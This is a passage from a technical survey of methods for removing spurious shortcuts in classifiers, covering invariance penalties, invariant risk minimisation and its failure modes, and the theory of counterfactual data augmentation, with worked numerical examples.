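| None | Slide stains that differ between hospitals | Both |
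| The label causes the attribute | Backgrounds in Waterbirds | Independence given the label |
| A common cause | Tone and helpfulness votes | Outright independence |
| Selection into the dataset | Only products with many reviews | Independence given the label |

No condition appears in every row, and Kaur and colleagues prove that any method that uses a single fixed condition fails on some dataset, even when there is only one attribute. If the core features also vary with the environment, a method must make the comparison within each environment too.

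Experiments show that a penalty can do harm when it doesn't match the causal structure of the data. Veitch and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, with a penalty on the distance between the distributions of its outputs for different values of $Z$. In one experiment, they planted a shortcut in product reviews by altering the words "the" and "a". The label was the review score, which causes the text, so the matching penalty compares outputs given the label. This penalty cut the flip rate to 1.4%. The outright penalty, which doesn't condition on the label, reached 2.8% at best and lowered accuracy. In another experiment, the model predicted whether a product was clothing, and the shortcut was the review's sentiment. The outright penalty made its predictions more sensitive to swapped adjectives than no penalty did. The bird example shows how this can happen.

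Kaur and colleagues found a milder effect on small NORB, a set of toy photographs in which they made the lighting correlate with the type of toy. Plain training gave 65.5% accuracy under new lighting. Penalties that made the learned features independent of the lighting gave 72.7% when the independence was unconditional, 79.7% when it was conditional on the label, and 85.4% when it was conditional on both label and environment. The last was the correct condition, because each environment contained different toys. Even the wrong conditions helped at a well-chosen penalty strength, but at high strengths accuracy fell below 40%. All these figures are optimistic, because they tuned the penalties on validation data that resembled the test data.

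These theorems assume almost nothing about the classifier, so they apply to deep networks as well as linear models, but they do make assumptions about the data. Engineers must record the attribute and know how it relates to the label, but Kaur and colleagues show that observed data cannot generally distinguish the last three rows of the table. The penalty is also hard to estimate. Veitch and colleagues compute it on each small batch of training examples, but a batch of 128 Waterbirds images contains only 1.5 waterbirds on land on average, and about a fifth of batches contain none.

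### Independence without invariance

Choosing the right condition does not guarantee invariance. Suppose gulls and pelicans each make up 20% of waterbirds, and a classifier recognises every waterbird on water except the gulls and every waterbird on land except the pelicans. It classifies 80% of waterbirds correctly on both backgrounds, so the gap given the label is 0 and worst-group accuracy looks normal. Yet changing the background flips the prediction for every gull and pelican, which together make up 40% of waterbirds.

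The condition concerns rates across a population, whereas counterfactual invariance concerns each individual input. Veitch and colleagues call this gap a fundamental restriction of observational data. They add that the condition can mislead when the training data lack some values of the attribute, or when an unrecorded common cause affects both the attribute and the input.

Full invariance may not be desirable either. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer and more detailed review, which readers find more helpful. A classifier that is invariant to enthusiasm must ignore this extra detail, even if it helps prediction in every setting. Veitch and colleagues prove that the best invariant classifier also has the best worst-case performance when the association is purely spurious and some technical conditions hold, but not in general.

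A penalty can enforce invariance if engineers can produce the counterfactuals. *Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks* (Duan and Montúfar, 2025) studies invariance to a known symmetry, such as rotation by a fixed angle, in networks with several layers but no non-linear activation functions. As the penalty on violations of the symmetry gets stronger, the best solution moves continuously towards that of a network with the symmetry built in. The only local minimum is the global one, so training cannot get stuck at a worse minimum. However, this result requires enough data to rule out redundant solutions and an exact formula for the transformation, which exists for a rotation but not for a change of hospital.

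### Invariant risk minimisation

The best-known penalty based on environments rather than shortcut labels is invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). With $\Phi$ as the representation of the input and $\beta$ as the final classifier, the objective is

$$\min_{\Phi,\beta}\ \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} L_e(\Phi,\beta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \beta \text{ minimises } L_e(\Phi,\cdot) \text{ for every } e.$$

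Here $E$ is the number of environments and $L_e$ is the loss in environment $e$. If the background agrees with the label 95% of the time in one environment and 80% in another, the best weight on the background differs between the two, so a representation that contains it should violate the constraint. The constrained problem is hard to solve, so engineers replace the constraint with a penalty, $\lambda\lVert\nabla_\beta L_e(\Phi,\beta)\rVert^2$, which is zero when no small change to $\beta$ would reduce the loss in that environment.

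Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, tested this reasoning on a simple model. The label $y$ is +1 or −1. The core features are normally distributed around $y\mu_c$ in every environment, and $d_e$ shortcut features are normally distributed around $y\mu_e$, where $\mu_e$ changes with the environment. With linear models and unlimited data from $E$ training environments, IRM recovers the best invariant classifier if $E > d_e$, but otherwise its solution relies on the shortcuts.

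The threshold comes from counting equations. A weighted sum of the shortcuts, $p^\top z_e$, satisfies the IRM constraint if the same final classifier is optimal for it in every environment. This requires $p^\top\mu_e$, divided by the environment's noise variance, to be the same in all of them. Each environment gives one equation in the $d_e$ unknown entries of $p$, so a solution usually exists when there are at most $d_e$ environments.

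Suppose X-rays from two hospitals contain two artefacts, each with noise of variance 1. For patients with the disease, the artefacts average 3 and 1 at the first hospital and 1 and 3 at the second, with the signs reversed for healthy patients. Each artefact's average differs between the hospitals, but their sum averages 4 at both, so it passes the invariance test. The sum gives the right diagnosis 99.8% of the time, compared with 84% for a core feature with an average of 1 and the same noise, so it also has the lower training loss. At a new hospital where both artefacts reverse, the sum is right 0.2% of the time. Adding a third training hospital with averages of 2 and 1 would rule out every combination of the two artefacts.

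Photographs and medical scans may contain hundreds of incidental features, while most datasets have only a few environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect $E$ to be far below $d_e$ for such data, which would leave too few environments to meet the threshold.

Their theorem for non-linear models is closer to deep learning, but it is weaker because it shows only that a failing classifier exists, not that gradient descent would find it. This classifier, which deep networks are flexible enough to represent, nearly minimises the penalised objective. It behaves like the best invariant classifier on the training environments, but like an ordinarily trained one in any environment that differs enough from them. If the correlations reverse there, its accuracy is almost zero. The penalty cannot exclude this classifier because the penalty depends only on how a classifier behaves where there are training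 data.

### The practical version of IRM

IRMv1, the version of IRM that people usually train, weakens the constraint further. It treats the network's whole output as the representation and the final classifier as a single number that multiplies it. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella et al., 2021) shows that this simplification can admit a non-invariant solution even with unlimited data.

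Their example has two inputs, both +1 or −1. The core feature disagrees with the label 10% of the time in every environment. The shortcut disagrees 20% of the time in one training environment, 25% in the other and 90% at test. Under squared loss, the simplified constraint becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_e\big[f(X)\,Y\big] = \mathbb{E}_e\big[f(X)^2\big] \quad \text{for every environment } e.$$

In words, multiplying all the predictions by a constant would not improve them in any environment. The first two columns of the table give the size of each rule's prediction when the two inputs agree and when they disagree.

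| Method | Inputs agree | Inputs disagree | Loss, training environments | Loss, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 and 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Exact IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 and 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Simplified IRM | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 and 0.17 | 0.38 |

The simplified version relies on the shortcut more than plain training does and has a higher test loss. More environments would not help, because both sides of the constraint are linear in the shortcut's error rate. A rule that satisfies the constraint at 20% and 25% therefore satisfies it at every rate, including the test rate of 90%, where both sides equal about 0.235.

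The harm here is limited to confidence, because all three rules choose the label indicated by the core feature and so are equally accurate. In a second example, the core feature is wrong 25% of the time and the shortcut 10% or 20%. IRMv1 finds the invariant rule there, while plain training follows the shortcut and is wrong 90% of the time at test. IRMv1 can therefore succeed or fail on problems with the same causal structure, depending on the error rates. Kamath and colleagues modelled this second example on Colored MNIST, a standard test where the colour of handwritten digits is the shortcut and a deep network could easily represent either solution. They also show that IRM is fragile with limited data, because a rule that is exactly invariant in the population will generally violate the constraint slightly in a sample.

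### How different the environments must be

Several environments are of little use if the shortcut behaves almost identically in all of them. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, use a diversity parameter, $\gamma$, to measure how much the shortcut varies across environments. For inputs with the same core features, they find the largest difference between environments in the average value of any one shortcut feature. $\gamma$ is the root mean square of this difference over the core features.

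In their main model, the inputs have $d$ dimensions, of which $k$ are core. The shortcut features equal $\mu_e Y$ plus noise, and only $\mu_e$ changes between environments. If $\mu_e$ is the same everywhere, the environments are statistically identical and no amount of data reveals which features are core. Otherwise, the number of examples needed per environment is proportional to

$$n^* \propto \frac{k(d-k)}{E\,\gamma^2}.$$

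With less data than half of $n^*$, every method has a large worst-case error. With more than twice $n^*$, some method recovers the core features with an error that shrinks as the data grow. If a single shortcut has strength 1.0 in one environment and 0.9 in the other, $\gamma$ is 0.1. Lowering the second strength to 0.5 raises $\gamma$ to 0.5 and cuts the data requirement by a factor of 25.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that a few diverse environments can be more informative than many similar ones. The formula supports this only in part, because it assumes that the environments differ in every shortcut direction by an amount comparable to $\gamma$. They note that this full-rank condition requires at least $d-k+1$ environments, which is one more than the number of shortcut dimensions and the same threshold as in Rosenfeld and colleagues' theorem. With fewer environments, a large $\gamma$ may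 mean only that one shortcut varies a lot while another hardly varies. Fewer environments are sometimes enough for structured data, but the formula does not apply in those cases.

The scaling also assumes normally distributed data and a linear relation between the core features and the label. Deep networks must also learn their features, so the formula is at best a rough guide for them. In simulations, raising $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of core features correctly identified from 20% to 100%.

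The evidence from real images is weaker. On Waterbirds, IRM's worst-group accuracy rose from 74% in a "low diversity" setting to 86% in a "high diversity" setting. But the high-diversity setting also removed the shared correlation between bird and background, so there was much less of a shortcut to learn. Plain training, which does not use environments, improved even more, from 68% to 84%. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about whether diversity helps the penalty.

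The paper's practical advice is still sensible. Engineers can compute each feature's correlation with the label in each environment. If the correlations barely change, collecting data from a different kind of source is likely to help more than collecting more from the same kind.

### Interpolation can rule out invariance

Invariance penalties can also fail when a network fits every training example perfectly. In the bird example, a network that has memorised the training set has no gap given the label on that set, so the penalty is zero however much the network relies on backgrounds for new pictures. The IRM penalty has the same weakness, because once a network classifies every training example correctly with high confidence, the logistic loss and its gradient are close to zero in every environment.

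Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022), in *Malign Overfitting*, prove a much more general result, which covers every learning method that separates its training data, whatever penalty it uses. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the inputs in an environment follow the distribution

$$x \mid y \sim \mathcal{N}\big(y\mu_c + y\,\theta\,\mu_s,\ \sigma^2 I\big).$$

The core direction $\mu_c$ and the shortcut direction $\mu_s$ are perpendicular, and $\theta$ sets the strength of the shortcut. The two training environments have $N_1$ and $N_2$ examples and shortcut strengths $\theta_1 = 1$ and $\theta_2$. The number of dimensions $d$ is much larger than the total number of examples $N$. A classifier's robust error is its highest error rate over all $\theta$ between −1 and 1.

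To exclude trivial memorisation of single points, the theorem concerns linear classifiers $w$ that separate the data with a normalised margin of at least $\gamma_m$:

$$\frac{y_i\, w^\top x_i}{\lVert w\rVert} > \gamma_m\sqrt{\sigma^2 d} \quad \text{for every example } i.$$

Theorem 1 requires more than 65 examples in each environment, $\gamma_m \le 1/(4\sqrt{N})$ and $\theta_2 > -N_1\gamma_m/\sqrt{288N_2}$. For any target error $\epsilon$, some choice of signal strengths, noise and dimension then makes three statements true, each with probability at least 99%:

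1. A particular two-stage algorithm learns a classifier with robust error below $\epsilon$.
2. A simple average of the examples, each multiplied by its label, separates the training data with a margin above $1/(4\sqrt{N})$.
3. Any learned classifier that separates the data with margin $\gamma_m$ has robust error of at least 1/2.

The third statement assumes that the core and shortcut directions are random, so that a method cannot have them built in. Some classifiers, such as $w = \mu_c$, separate the data and ignore the shortcut. But the training data do not contain enough information to distinguish $w = \mu_c$ from the many other separating classifiers.

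The proof first shows that a learned classifier is effectively a weighted sum of the training examples, $w = \sum_i \beta_i y_i x_i$. Any other component has negligible overlap with $\mu_c$ and $\mu_s$ in high dimensions, because its direction is unrelated to them. The examples are nearly perpendicular, so each example's margin comes mostly from its own term in the sum. Roughly speaking, separating the data therefore requires a positive weight on every example.

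Let $B_1$ and $B_2$ be the total weights on the two environments. The classifier's alignment with each direction is then approximately

$$w^\top\mu_s \approx \lVert\mu_s\rVert^2(B_1 + \theta_2B_2), \qquad w^\top\mu_c \approx \lVert\mu_c\rVert^2(B_1 + B_2).$$

Removing the shortcut requires $B_1 + \theta_2B_2 = 0$, which positive weights cannot satisfy if $\theta_2 \geq 0$. When the shortcut signal is strong enough relative to the core signal, the classifier aligns with the shortcut at least as much as with the core feature. Some reversed value of $\theta$ then cancels the core signal, and the classifier is right only half the time.

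### The two-stage escape

The algorithm in the first statement avoids the problem by imposing invariance on data that it has not already fitted. It splits each environment's examples in half. It uses the first half to build a separate classifier for each environment, $w_1$ and $w_2$, by multiplying each example by its label and averaging the results. It then uses the second half to choose two numbers, $v_1$ and $v_2$, and returns $v_1w_1 + v_2w_2$. It chooses the numbers that maximise the total score for the correct labels, subject to positive examples having the same average score in both environments.

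Suppose that $\theta_1 = 1$ and $\theta_2 = 0.5$. Apart from noise, $w_1$ equals $\mu_c + \mu_s$ and $w_2$ equals $\mu_c + 0.5\mu_s$. The constraint leads to $v_1 = -0.5$ and $v_2 = 1$, which gives

$$w_2 - 0.5\,w_1 = 0.5\,\mu_c.$$

The shortcut cancels and half the core signal remains. However, the first environment's examples from stage one get a negative weight. As a result, in the high-dimensional setting of the theorem, the final classifier gets nearly all of those examples wrong, although it classifies new ones correctly. The second stage fits only two numbers, so it cannot memorise its data, but it needs the environments to differ. The guarantee assumes that $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are more than 0.1 apart.

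Wald and colleagues tested the theory in simulations with 800 examples in one environment and 100 in the other. In low dimensions, IRMv1 and several other invariance methods had better robust accuracy than plain training. As the dimension grew, they all fitted the training data perfectly and their advantage disappeared, while the two-stage algorithm still worked.

Deep networks meet the condition on fitting the data, since they often interpolate. It is less clear whether they meet the others. The theorem covers linear classifiers with random signal directions, whereas a pretrained network already has features that favour some directions over others. Wald and colleagues believe that the result extends to non-linear classifiers but have not proved it.

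The theorem also permits only a narrow range of $\theta_2$. With equally large environments and the largest margin allowed, $\theta_2$ must be above about −0.01, so the theorem covers a shortcut that weakens or disappears in the second environment but not one that clearly reverses. It would allow every value of $\theta_2$ only if the first environment were about 4,600 times as large as the second. If Waterbirds is split by whether the background matches the bird, the shortcut reverses completely between the two environments, but the matching one is only 19 times as large as the other, so the theorem does not cover this split. Even so, Wald and colleagues found that a penalty stopped working on Waterbirds features once the model interpolated. The more general lesson, that a penalty computed on memorised examples carries little information, does not depend on these constants.

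### Computational hardness

Even with enough varied data and no memorisation, finding the invariant features might take too long. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (2025) proves that deciding whether two environments share a non-trivial invariant solution is NP-hard, even for linear models. If P ≠ NP, as is widely believed, no algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. This is a worst-case result, so typical cases may be much easier. The paper also proposes an efficient estimator that works under additional conditions.

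Zhou and colleagues aim for a stronger kind of result, about randomly generated data. They assume a "primitive", a source of examples $(Z, Y)$ in which the label $Y$ depends on the input $Z$ only through one hidden direction $v$ with few non-zero entries. They also assume that an exhaustive search can find $v$ from a moderate number of examples, but that no polynomial-time algorithm can find it even approximately.

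They then turn this source into a shortcut problem. In each environment $e$, they draw fresh examples from the source and add one feature,

$$W = \mu_e Y + \text{noise},$$

whose strength $\mu_e$ varies with the environment. $W$ is a shortcut, and the only invariant predictive direction is $v$. An algorithm that recovered the invariant direction would therefore also recover $v$, which contradicts the assumption. Two environments are enough for the construction, and they can be very different from each other, so the difficulty does not come from low diversity.

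The argument depends almost entirely on the primitive. Zhou and colleagues motivate it with the planted clique problem, finding a hidden group of fully connected nodes in an otherwise random network. Researchers widely believe this problem is hard when the group is small. But Zhou and colleagues state that the primitive does not follow directly from existing results on planted cliques, and they list its hardness as an assumption. A simple linear version with normally distributed data would not qualify, because the correlation between each input and the label can reveal $v$ quickly. The hardness result and the $1/\gamma^2$ formula therefore concern different models.

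The added shortcut $W$ is also easy to detect by comparing its covariance with $Y$ across environments, and finding $v$ would be just as hard without it. The theorem therefore shows that recovering invariant features is hard when the core feature is hard to find, not that removing a shortcut adds difficulty.

Gradient descent on a deep network runs in polynomial time when the network and the number of steps are of moderate size, so the barrier would apply to it on data of this kind. There is little reason to think that ordinary images are such data, since networks already learn to recognise birds when the background is uninformative. Zhou and colleagues list conditions under which efficient methods should succeed. One is that the shortcut's correlation with the label visibly changes between environments, and they suggest that Waterbirds, CelebA and Colored MNIST approximately meet it. In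 their simulations, exhaustive search needed up to 27 times fewer examples than the best fast method, but these simulations did not use the hard construction, and most had only 20 features, 4 of them core, which leaves 4,845 combinations to check. On the standard image benchmarks, interpolation or too few environments is a more likely explanation of failure than computational hardness.

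## Mathematical analyses of counterfactual augmentation

Invariance penalties use statistics to estimate how a classifier would behave if only the shortcut changed. Counterfactual augmentation adds examples of this change to the training data. In simple models, training on edits that are correct and cover every relevant feature produces the invariant classifier. Training on incomplete edits can produce a worse classifier than training without augmentation. Wrong edits do more harm when the edits leave more shortcuts uncovered, and under some conditions a single wrong edit produces a classifier that does not use the core feature.

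### Complete and correct edits

Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023), in *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization*, analyse label-preserving edits to clinical notes. The shortcut is the writing style of the caregiver, who may see mostly patients with one condition. Suppose that for every patient $i$ someone could supply the note $x_i(c)$ that each of the $K$ caregivers would have written. The training loss is then an average over all these versions:

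$$\frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\ell\big(h(x_i(c)),\,y_i\big).$$

Here $N$ is the number of patients, $h$ is the classifier and $\ell$ is the loss on one note. Every diagnosis now appears equally often in every style, so style carries no information about the diagnosis. With unlimited data, the average equals the loss in a population where patients see caregivers at random.

Feder and colleagues prove that the best classifier for the random-assignment population uses only the medical content of the note. Its accuracy stays the same however the link between caregivers and diagnoses changes. No other classifier has a higher worst-case accuracy, because the random-assignment population is one of the possible cases and no classifier does better there. The proof assumes that every note reveals its medical content in full, whatever its style.

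Label-flipping edits can remove a shortcut that nobody has identified. Joshi and He (2021) show this in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, using the model of Rosenfeld and colleagues. In this model, the labels $y = +1$ and $y = -1$ are equally common, and the core features $x_r$ and the shortcuts $x_s$ are normally distributed around $y\mu_r$ and $y\mu_s$.

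The edit shifts the core features by $-2y\mu_r$, which moves them from the centre of one class to the centre of the other. It changes the label to $-y$ and leaves the shortcuts unchanged. In the combined data, each shortcut value occurs once with each label, so its covariance with the label is zero. Its covariance with the core features is also zero, because the contributions from the originals and the copies cancel. Least squares therefore puts no weight on the shortcuts and gives the core features the weights they would have if no shortcut existed.

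This works only if the edit leaves the shortcut unchanged. If someone who replaces a gull with a woodpecker also replaces the lake with a forest, the copy is another typical training picture. In the model, the copies then have the same distribution as the originals, so augmentation has no effect.

### Label-flipping edits that miss a core feature

Counterfactual augmentation removes reliance on shortcuts, but for the same reason it also removes reliance on any core feature that the editors leave unchanged. The core features can be split into $x_{r1}$, which the editors change, and $x_{r2}$, which they do not. Like a shortcut, each value of $x_{r2}$ occurs once with each label, so least squares cannot distinguish it from a shortcut. For example, if editors of bird images always change the plumage and never the bill, the bill is uncorrelated with the label in the augmented data, even though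 it is a core feature.

Proposition 1 in Joshi and He compares the resulting model with one trained without augmentation. It assumes that the noise has variance 1, that $\mu_r$ and $\mu_s$ have length 1, and that at test time the shortcut is pure noise. A model's error is the mean squared gap between its output and that of the invariant model. Without augmentation, least squares gives the weights $\mu_r/3$ and $\mu_s/3$, whereas the invariant model has $\mu_r/2$ and 0, and the error is 1/6. Let $a = \lVert\mu_{r1}\rVert^2$ be the edited features' share of the core signal. According to the proposition, incomplete edits give a larger error than no augmentation if

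$$a < \frac{1+\sqrt{13}}{6} \approx 0.767.$$

The qualitative claim is right, but the threshold is not. The proof omits the correlation between the edited and unedited core features, which exists because both follow the label. Including it gives the incomplete edits an error of

$$\frac{1-a}{2(1+a)},$$

which exceeds 1/6 only when $a$ is below 0.5. Under these assumptions, edits are better than none once they cover half of the core signal.

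Classification accuracy gives the same threshold of 0.5. The table shows accuracy in this model under three kinds of test data.

| Training data | Shortcut intact | Shortcut is noise | Shortcut reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 92% | 76% | 50% |
| Edits cover 25% of the core signal | 69% | 69% | 69% |
| Edits cover 60% | 78% | 78% | 78% |
| Edits cover everything | 84% | 84% | 84% |

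Proposition 1 concerns only the middle column. If the shortcut reverses, the unaugmented classifier does no better than chance, and even edits that cover a quarter of the core signal improve on it. If the shortcut stays intact, every kind of augmentation lowers accuracy. Whether incomplete edits help therefore depends on both their coverage and how far the shortcut is likely to shift.

### Label-preserving edits that miss a shortcut

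In a single-author preprint, Alavi analyses the corresponding problem for label-preserving edits. Alavi drafted the proofs with help from AI tools, and a separate model-based review checked them. The central results follow from a few lines of algebra, so they are fairly easy to verify.

The model has one core feature and several shortcuts. Each of these features indicates the right class with a fixed probability, and they are independent of one another within each class. An edit covers a shortcut if it randomises its value, for example by tossing a coin to choose between a land and a water background. Training uses only edited inputs, in which every covered shortcut is random.

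With unlimited data, logistic regression gives each covered shortcut a weight of exactly zero. Every other feature keeps its log-odds, the same weight as without augmentation. Let $s_c$ be the log-odds of the core feature, $s_j$ those of shortcut $j$, $U$ the set of uncovered shortcuts and $F$ the set of shortcuts that point to the wrong class. For inputs whose core feature is right, the score in favour of the correct label is

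$$M(F) = s_c + \sum_{j \in U,\ j \notin F} s_j - \sum_{j \in U,\ j \in F} s_j.$$

The classifier is right when $M(F)$ is positive. Suppose the core feature predicts the label correctly 90% of the time, shortcut A 95% and shortcut B 85%. Their log-odds are 2.20, 2.94 and 1.73. The table gives each group's score, followed by the overall accuracy on data resembling the original training set.

| | No edits | Edits cover B | Edits cover A | Edits cover both |
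|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither reversed | 6.88 | 5.14 | 3.93 | 2.20 |
| A reversed | 0.99 | −0.75 | 3.93 | 2.20 |
| B reversed | 3.41 | 5.14 | 0.46 | 2.20 |
| Both reversed | −2.48 | −0.75 | 0.46 | 2.20 |
| Accuracy on ordinary data | 97.4% | 95% | 90% | 90% |

Without edits, the classifier in effect takes a majority vote of the three features. When A is reversed, the core feature and B outvote it, so the classifier is right. Covering B removes B's vote. The weight on A has not changed, but A now outvotes the core feature, so the classifier is wrong on the group with A reversed. Alavi offers this as a mechanism for the Whac-A-Mole effect and gives an exact condition. Covering a shortcut $j$ that points to the right class in some group makes the classifier go from right to wrong on that group if the group's score was positive but no larger than $s_j$.

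The lowest score over all groups can only rise with coverage, so worst-group accuracy never falls, though it may not rise. Covering B raises the lowest score from −2.48 to −0.75, but worst-group accuracy stays at zero and the number of failing groups increases from one to two.

Covering A alone lets the classifier classify every group correctly, even though it still uses B. In general, coverage is sufficient when the core feature's log-odds exceed the combined log-odds of the uncovered shortcuts, so the smallest sufficient set consists of the strongest shortcuts. However, an engineer comparing the two edits on ordinary validation data would see 95% accuracy for covering B and 90% for covering A, and would probably choose to cover B, which is the harmful edit.

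The effect of each edit on the classifier's score is a better guide. Randomising a shortcut reverses it half the time, and each reversal changes the score by twice the shortcut's log-odds. The average absolute change therefore equals the log-odds, and ranking edits by this change puts A before B.

The same additive rule holds for the max-margin classifier, with each feature's squared scale replacing its log-odds, when the core feature and the uncovered shortcuts are never wrong in training. In this setting, counting changed predictions can miss a dangerous combination of shortcuts. Alavi gives the example of a core feature with a squared scale of 1 and two shortcuts with 0.8 each. Reversing either shortcut alone in a training example doesn't change the prediction, since 1 + 0.8 − 0.8 is positive, but reversing both changes it, since 1 − 0.8 − 0.8 is negative.

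Alavi also tested the logistic rule in simulations with three or five shortcuts of random strength. With 100,000 training examples, the rule and the fitted classifier gave different results in 0.39% of 7,680 group evaluations, all of them near-ties. Of the groups predicted to get worse when one more shortcut was covered, 98.4% did. Ranking edits by their effect on the score recovered the correct order in 94–98% of cases. Because the simulated data came from the theory's own model, these results confirm the algebra and show that finite samples are adequate, but they are not evidence about real images.

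### Editing only part of the training set

Engineers often keep the original examples when they add edited copies. When a random half of the simulated inputs kept their original shortcuts, only 35% of the degradations that Alavi predicted occurred, because the classifier still gave some weight to the shortcuts that the augmentation covered.

In the example, if half the training images are given a random value of A, then A matches the label in 72.5% of all training images, and its weight falls to 0.97, about a third of the original. The group with both shortcuts reversed then has a score of 2.20 − 0.97 − 1.73 = −0.50, so the classifier still gets it wrong. Randomising A leads the classifier to get every group right only if at least 75% of the training images are edited.

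The originals can be kept if each copy has the opposite value of A instead of a random one. A then predicts the label correctly in exactly half of the combined data, and its weight is zero. The augmented loss of Feder and colleagues applies the same principle by including every patient's note in every style. Adding one copy with a randomly chosen background does not balance the data this way.

### How many false accepts a classifier can tolerate

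A false accept keeps the old label although the edit has changed the core feature, so it makes the core feature look less reliable. If $p$ is the original probability that the core feature is right and a share $\delta$ of accepted edits are false accepts, the core feature is right in training with probability

$$p_\delta = p(1-\delta) + (1-p)\delta.$$

The worst group is classified correctly only if the log-odds of $p_\delta$ exceed $R_U$, the combined log-odds of the uncovered shortcuts. Solving for $\delta$ gives the tolerance in Alavi's Theorem 4:

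$$\delta^* = \frac{p - \sigma(R_U)}{2p-1}, \qquad \sigma(R) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-R}}.$$

When only shortcut A is covered, B remains, and $\sigma(R_U)$ is B's accuracy, 85%. The core feature must therefore predict the label correctly in more than 85% of the edited training data. It starts at 90%, so the threshold for the false-accept rate is (0.90 − 0.85)/0.80 = 6.25%. When both shortcuts are covered, the core feature only has to do better than chance, and the threshold rises to (0.90 − 0.50)/0.80 = 50%. Covering more shortcuts therefore also makes the classifier less sensitive to mistakes in the edits. In the simulations, the observed threshold was always within 0.01 of the value given by the formula.

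These figures assume equally common classes. When one class is more common, the classifier starts with a bias towards it, which reduces the tolerance for the other. Alavi's correction replaces $R_U$ with $R_U + |\ln(\pi/(1-\pi))|$, where $\pi$ is the share of one class. A 60:40 split reduces the tolerance from 6.25% to 0.7% with A covered, and from 50% to 37.5% with both covered. Alavi derived the correction only after an image experiment had failed at error rates below the limit given by the balanced formula.

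The formula also assumes that false accepts are equally likely for every label and every combination of shortcuts. An image editor that damages mainly small birds over open sea would violate this assumption, and the overall false-accept rate would then predict the harm poorly.

### How one false accept can ruin a max-margin classifier

The tolerance can fall to zero when the training data are noiseless. Suppose the core feature and shortcut B always predict the label correctly in the original data, while the edits cover shortcut A. The core feature takes values of ±2 and B takes values of ±1, so the core feature's squared scale is four times B's. Without false accepts, the max-margin classifier puts twice as much weight on the core feature as on B and correctly classifies inputs with B reversed.

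Now add one false accept, in which the core feature is wrong but B still agrees with the recorded label. Pair it with a genuine edited example that has the opposite value of A relative to the label. The two margins are

$$-2w_c + w_A + w_B \quad\text{and}\quad 2w_c - w_A + w_B,$$

and their average is $w_B$. The smallest margin in the training set cannot exceed this average. For weights of a fixed total length, it is largest when all the weight is on B, which gives every example, including the false accept, the same margin. The max-margin classifier therefore gives the core feature a weight of zero and misclassifies every input with B reversed. It makes no difference whether the training set contains ten genuine examples or a million, because the smallest margin does not depend on how many examples have a larger one.

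Suppose the core feature is the bird and B is a watermark that appears only on waterbird pictures. A false accept might show a woodpecker with the watermark, labelled "waterbird". A classifier that ignores backgrounds cannot distinguish this image from a genuine woodpecker picture with the watermark, so if it fits the false accept's label, it must misclassify the genuine picture.

In Alavi's simulation, one false accept among 1,000 examples reduced worst-group accuracy to zero after 873 steps of gradient descent, when the classifier fitted that example. An L2 penalty restored some tolerance of false accepts, because fitting one bad example then improved the training objective too little to make the classifier abandon the core feature.

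In the example with scales of 2 and 1, the classifier tolerates a higher false-accept rate when the penalty is stronger. With the logistic loss averaged over examples and a penalty of $\lambda(w_c^2 + w_A^2 + w_B^2)$, the rate can be as high as 14% at $\lambda = 0.1$, 2.8% at $\lambda = 0.01$ and 0.4% at $\lambda = 0.001$. The penalty helps only if the core feature has the larger scale. If B has the larger scale, the classifier fails on inputs with B reversed even without false accepts, and no penalty strength corrects that.

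The theorem holds only under narrow conditions. A single genuine training example in which B is wrong rules out the solution that uses only B, since that solution would misclassify it. Waterbirds contains many examples in which its own shortcut is wrong, such as its 56 waterbirds on land. If edits cover every shortcut, no linear classifier can separate the data once such a false accept is present, so the max-margin result no longer applies.

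### Edits that are imprecise

Edits can also be inexact without changing the class. For alternative notes generated by a language model, Feder and colleagues bound a classifier's error in the random-assignment population by the sum of its error on the augmented training set, a term that depends on the number of patients, the average statistical distance between generated and real notes in each style, and a term called $\lambda_{\text{aug}}$.

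The paper's main text defines this last term as a difference between two error rates. This difference is zero when the generated notes are perfect. The proof instead defines the term as the sum of the best robust classifier's error on the augmented data and its error in the random-assignment population, and only this definition is correct in general.

To see why, suppose that half the patients are ill and that notes reveal the diagnosis perfectly. A generator gives 40% of the patients in each group a realistic note for the wrong diagnosis. As a collection, the generated notes are indistinguishable from real ones, so the statistical distance is zero. With unlimited data, the main-text bound then implies that a classifier that always gives the wrong diagnosis has an error of at most 60%, but its error is 100%. The version of the bound in the proof adds the missing 40%. Checking that generated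 notes look realistic overall would therefore not detect these mismatches. Feder and colleagues suggest comparing generated and real notes among patients with similar records, which would reveal the problem if the records used for matching include the diagnosis.

They also simulated imprecise edits. Each of eight attribute values gave the shortcut features a different average. An exact edit moved an example the full distance from one average to another, while a corrupted edit moved it only part of the way. The core features never changed, so the errors were failures to remove the shortcut, not false accepts. Corruption did more harm when the shortcut was more strongly correlated with the label. Yet under strong correlation, augmentation with edits that typically moved only a fifth of the distance outperformed the other methods, including reweighting, which gives more weight to rare combinations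 of label and attribute. Reweighting was preferable only when corruption was strong.

Bai and colleagues study a different kind of imprecision in *From Invariant Representations to Invariant Data* (2025). According to Alavi, their theory bounds the error on shifted data when the counterfactuals' features are noisy. Their method is a form of matching, which aims to give an original and its counterfactual the same score. The contrast with false accepts is clear in a model with one core feature and one shortcut.

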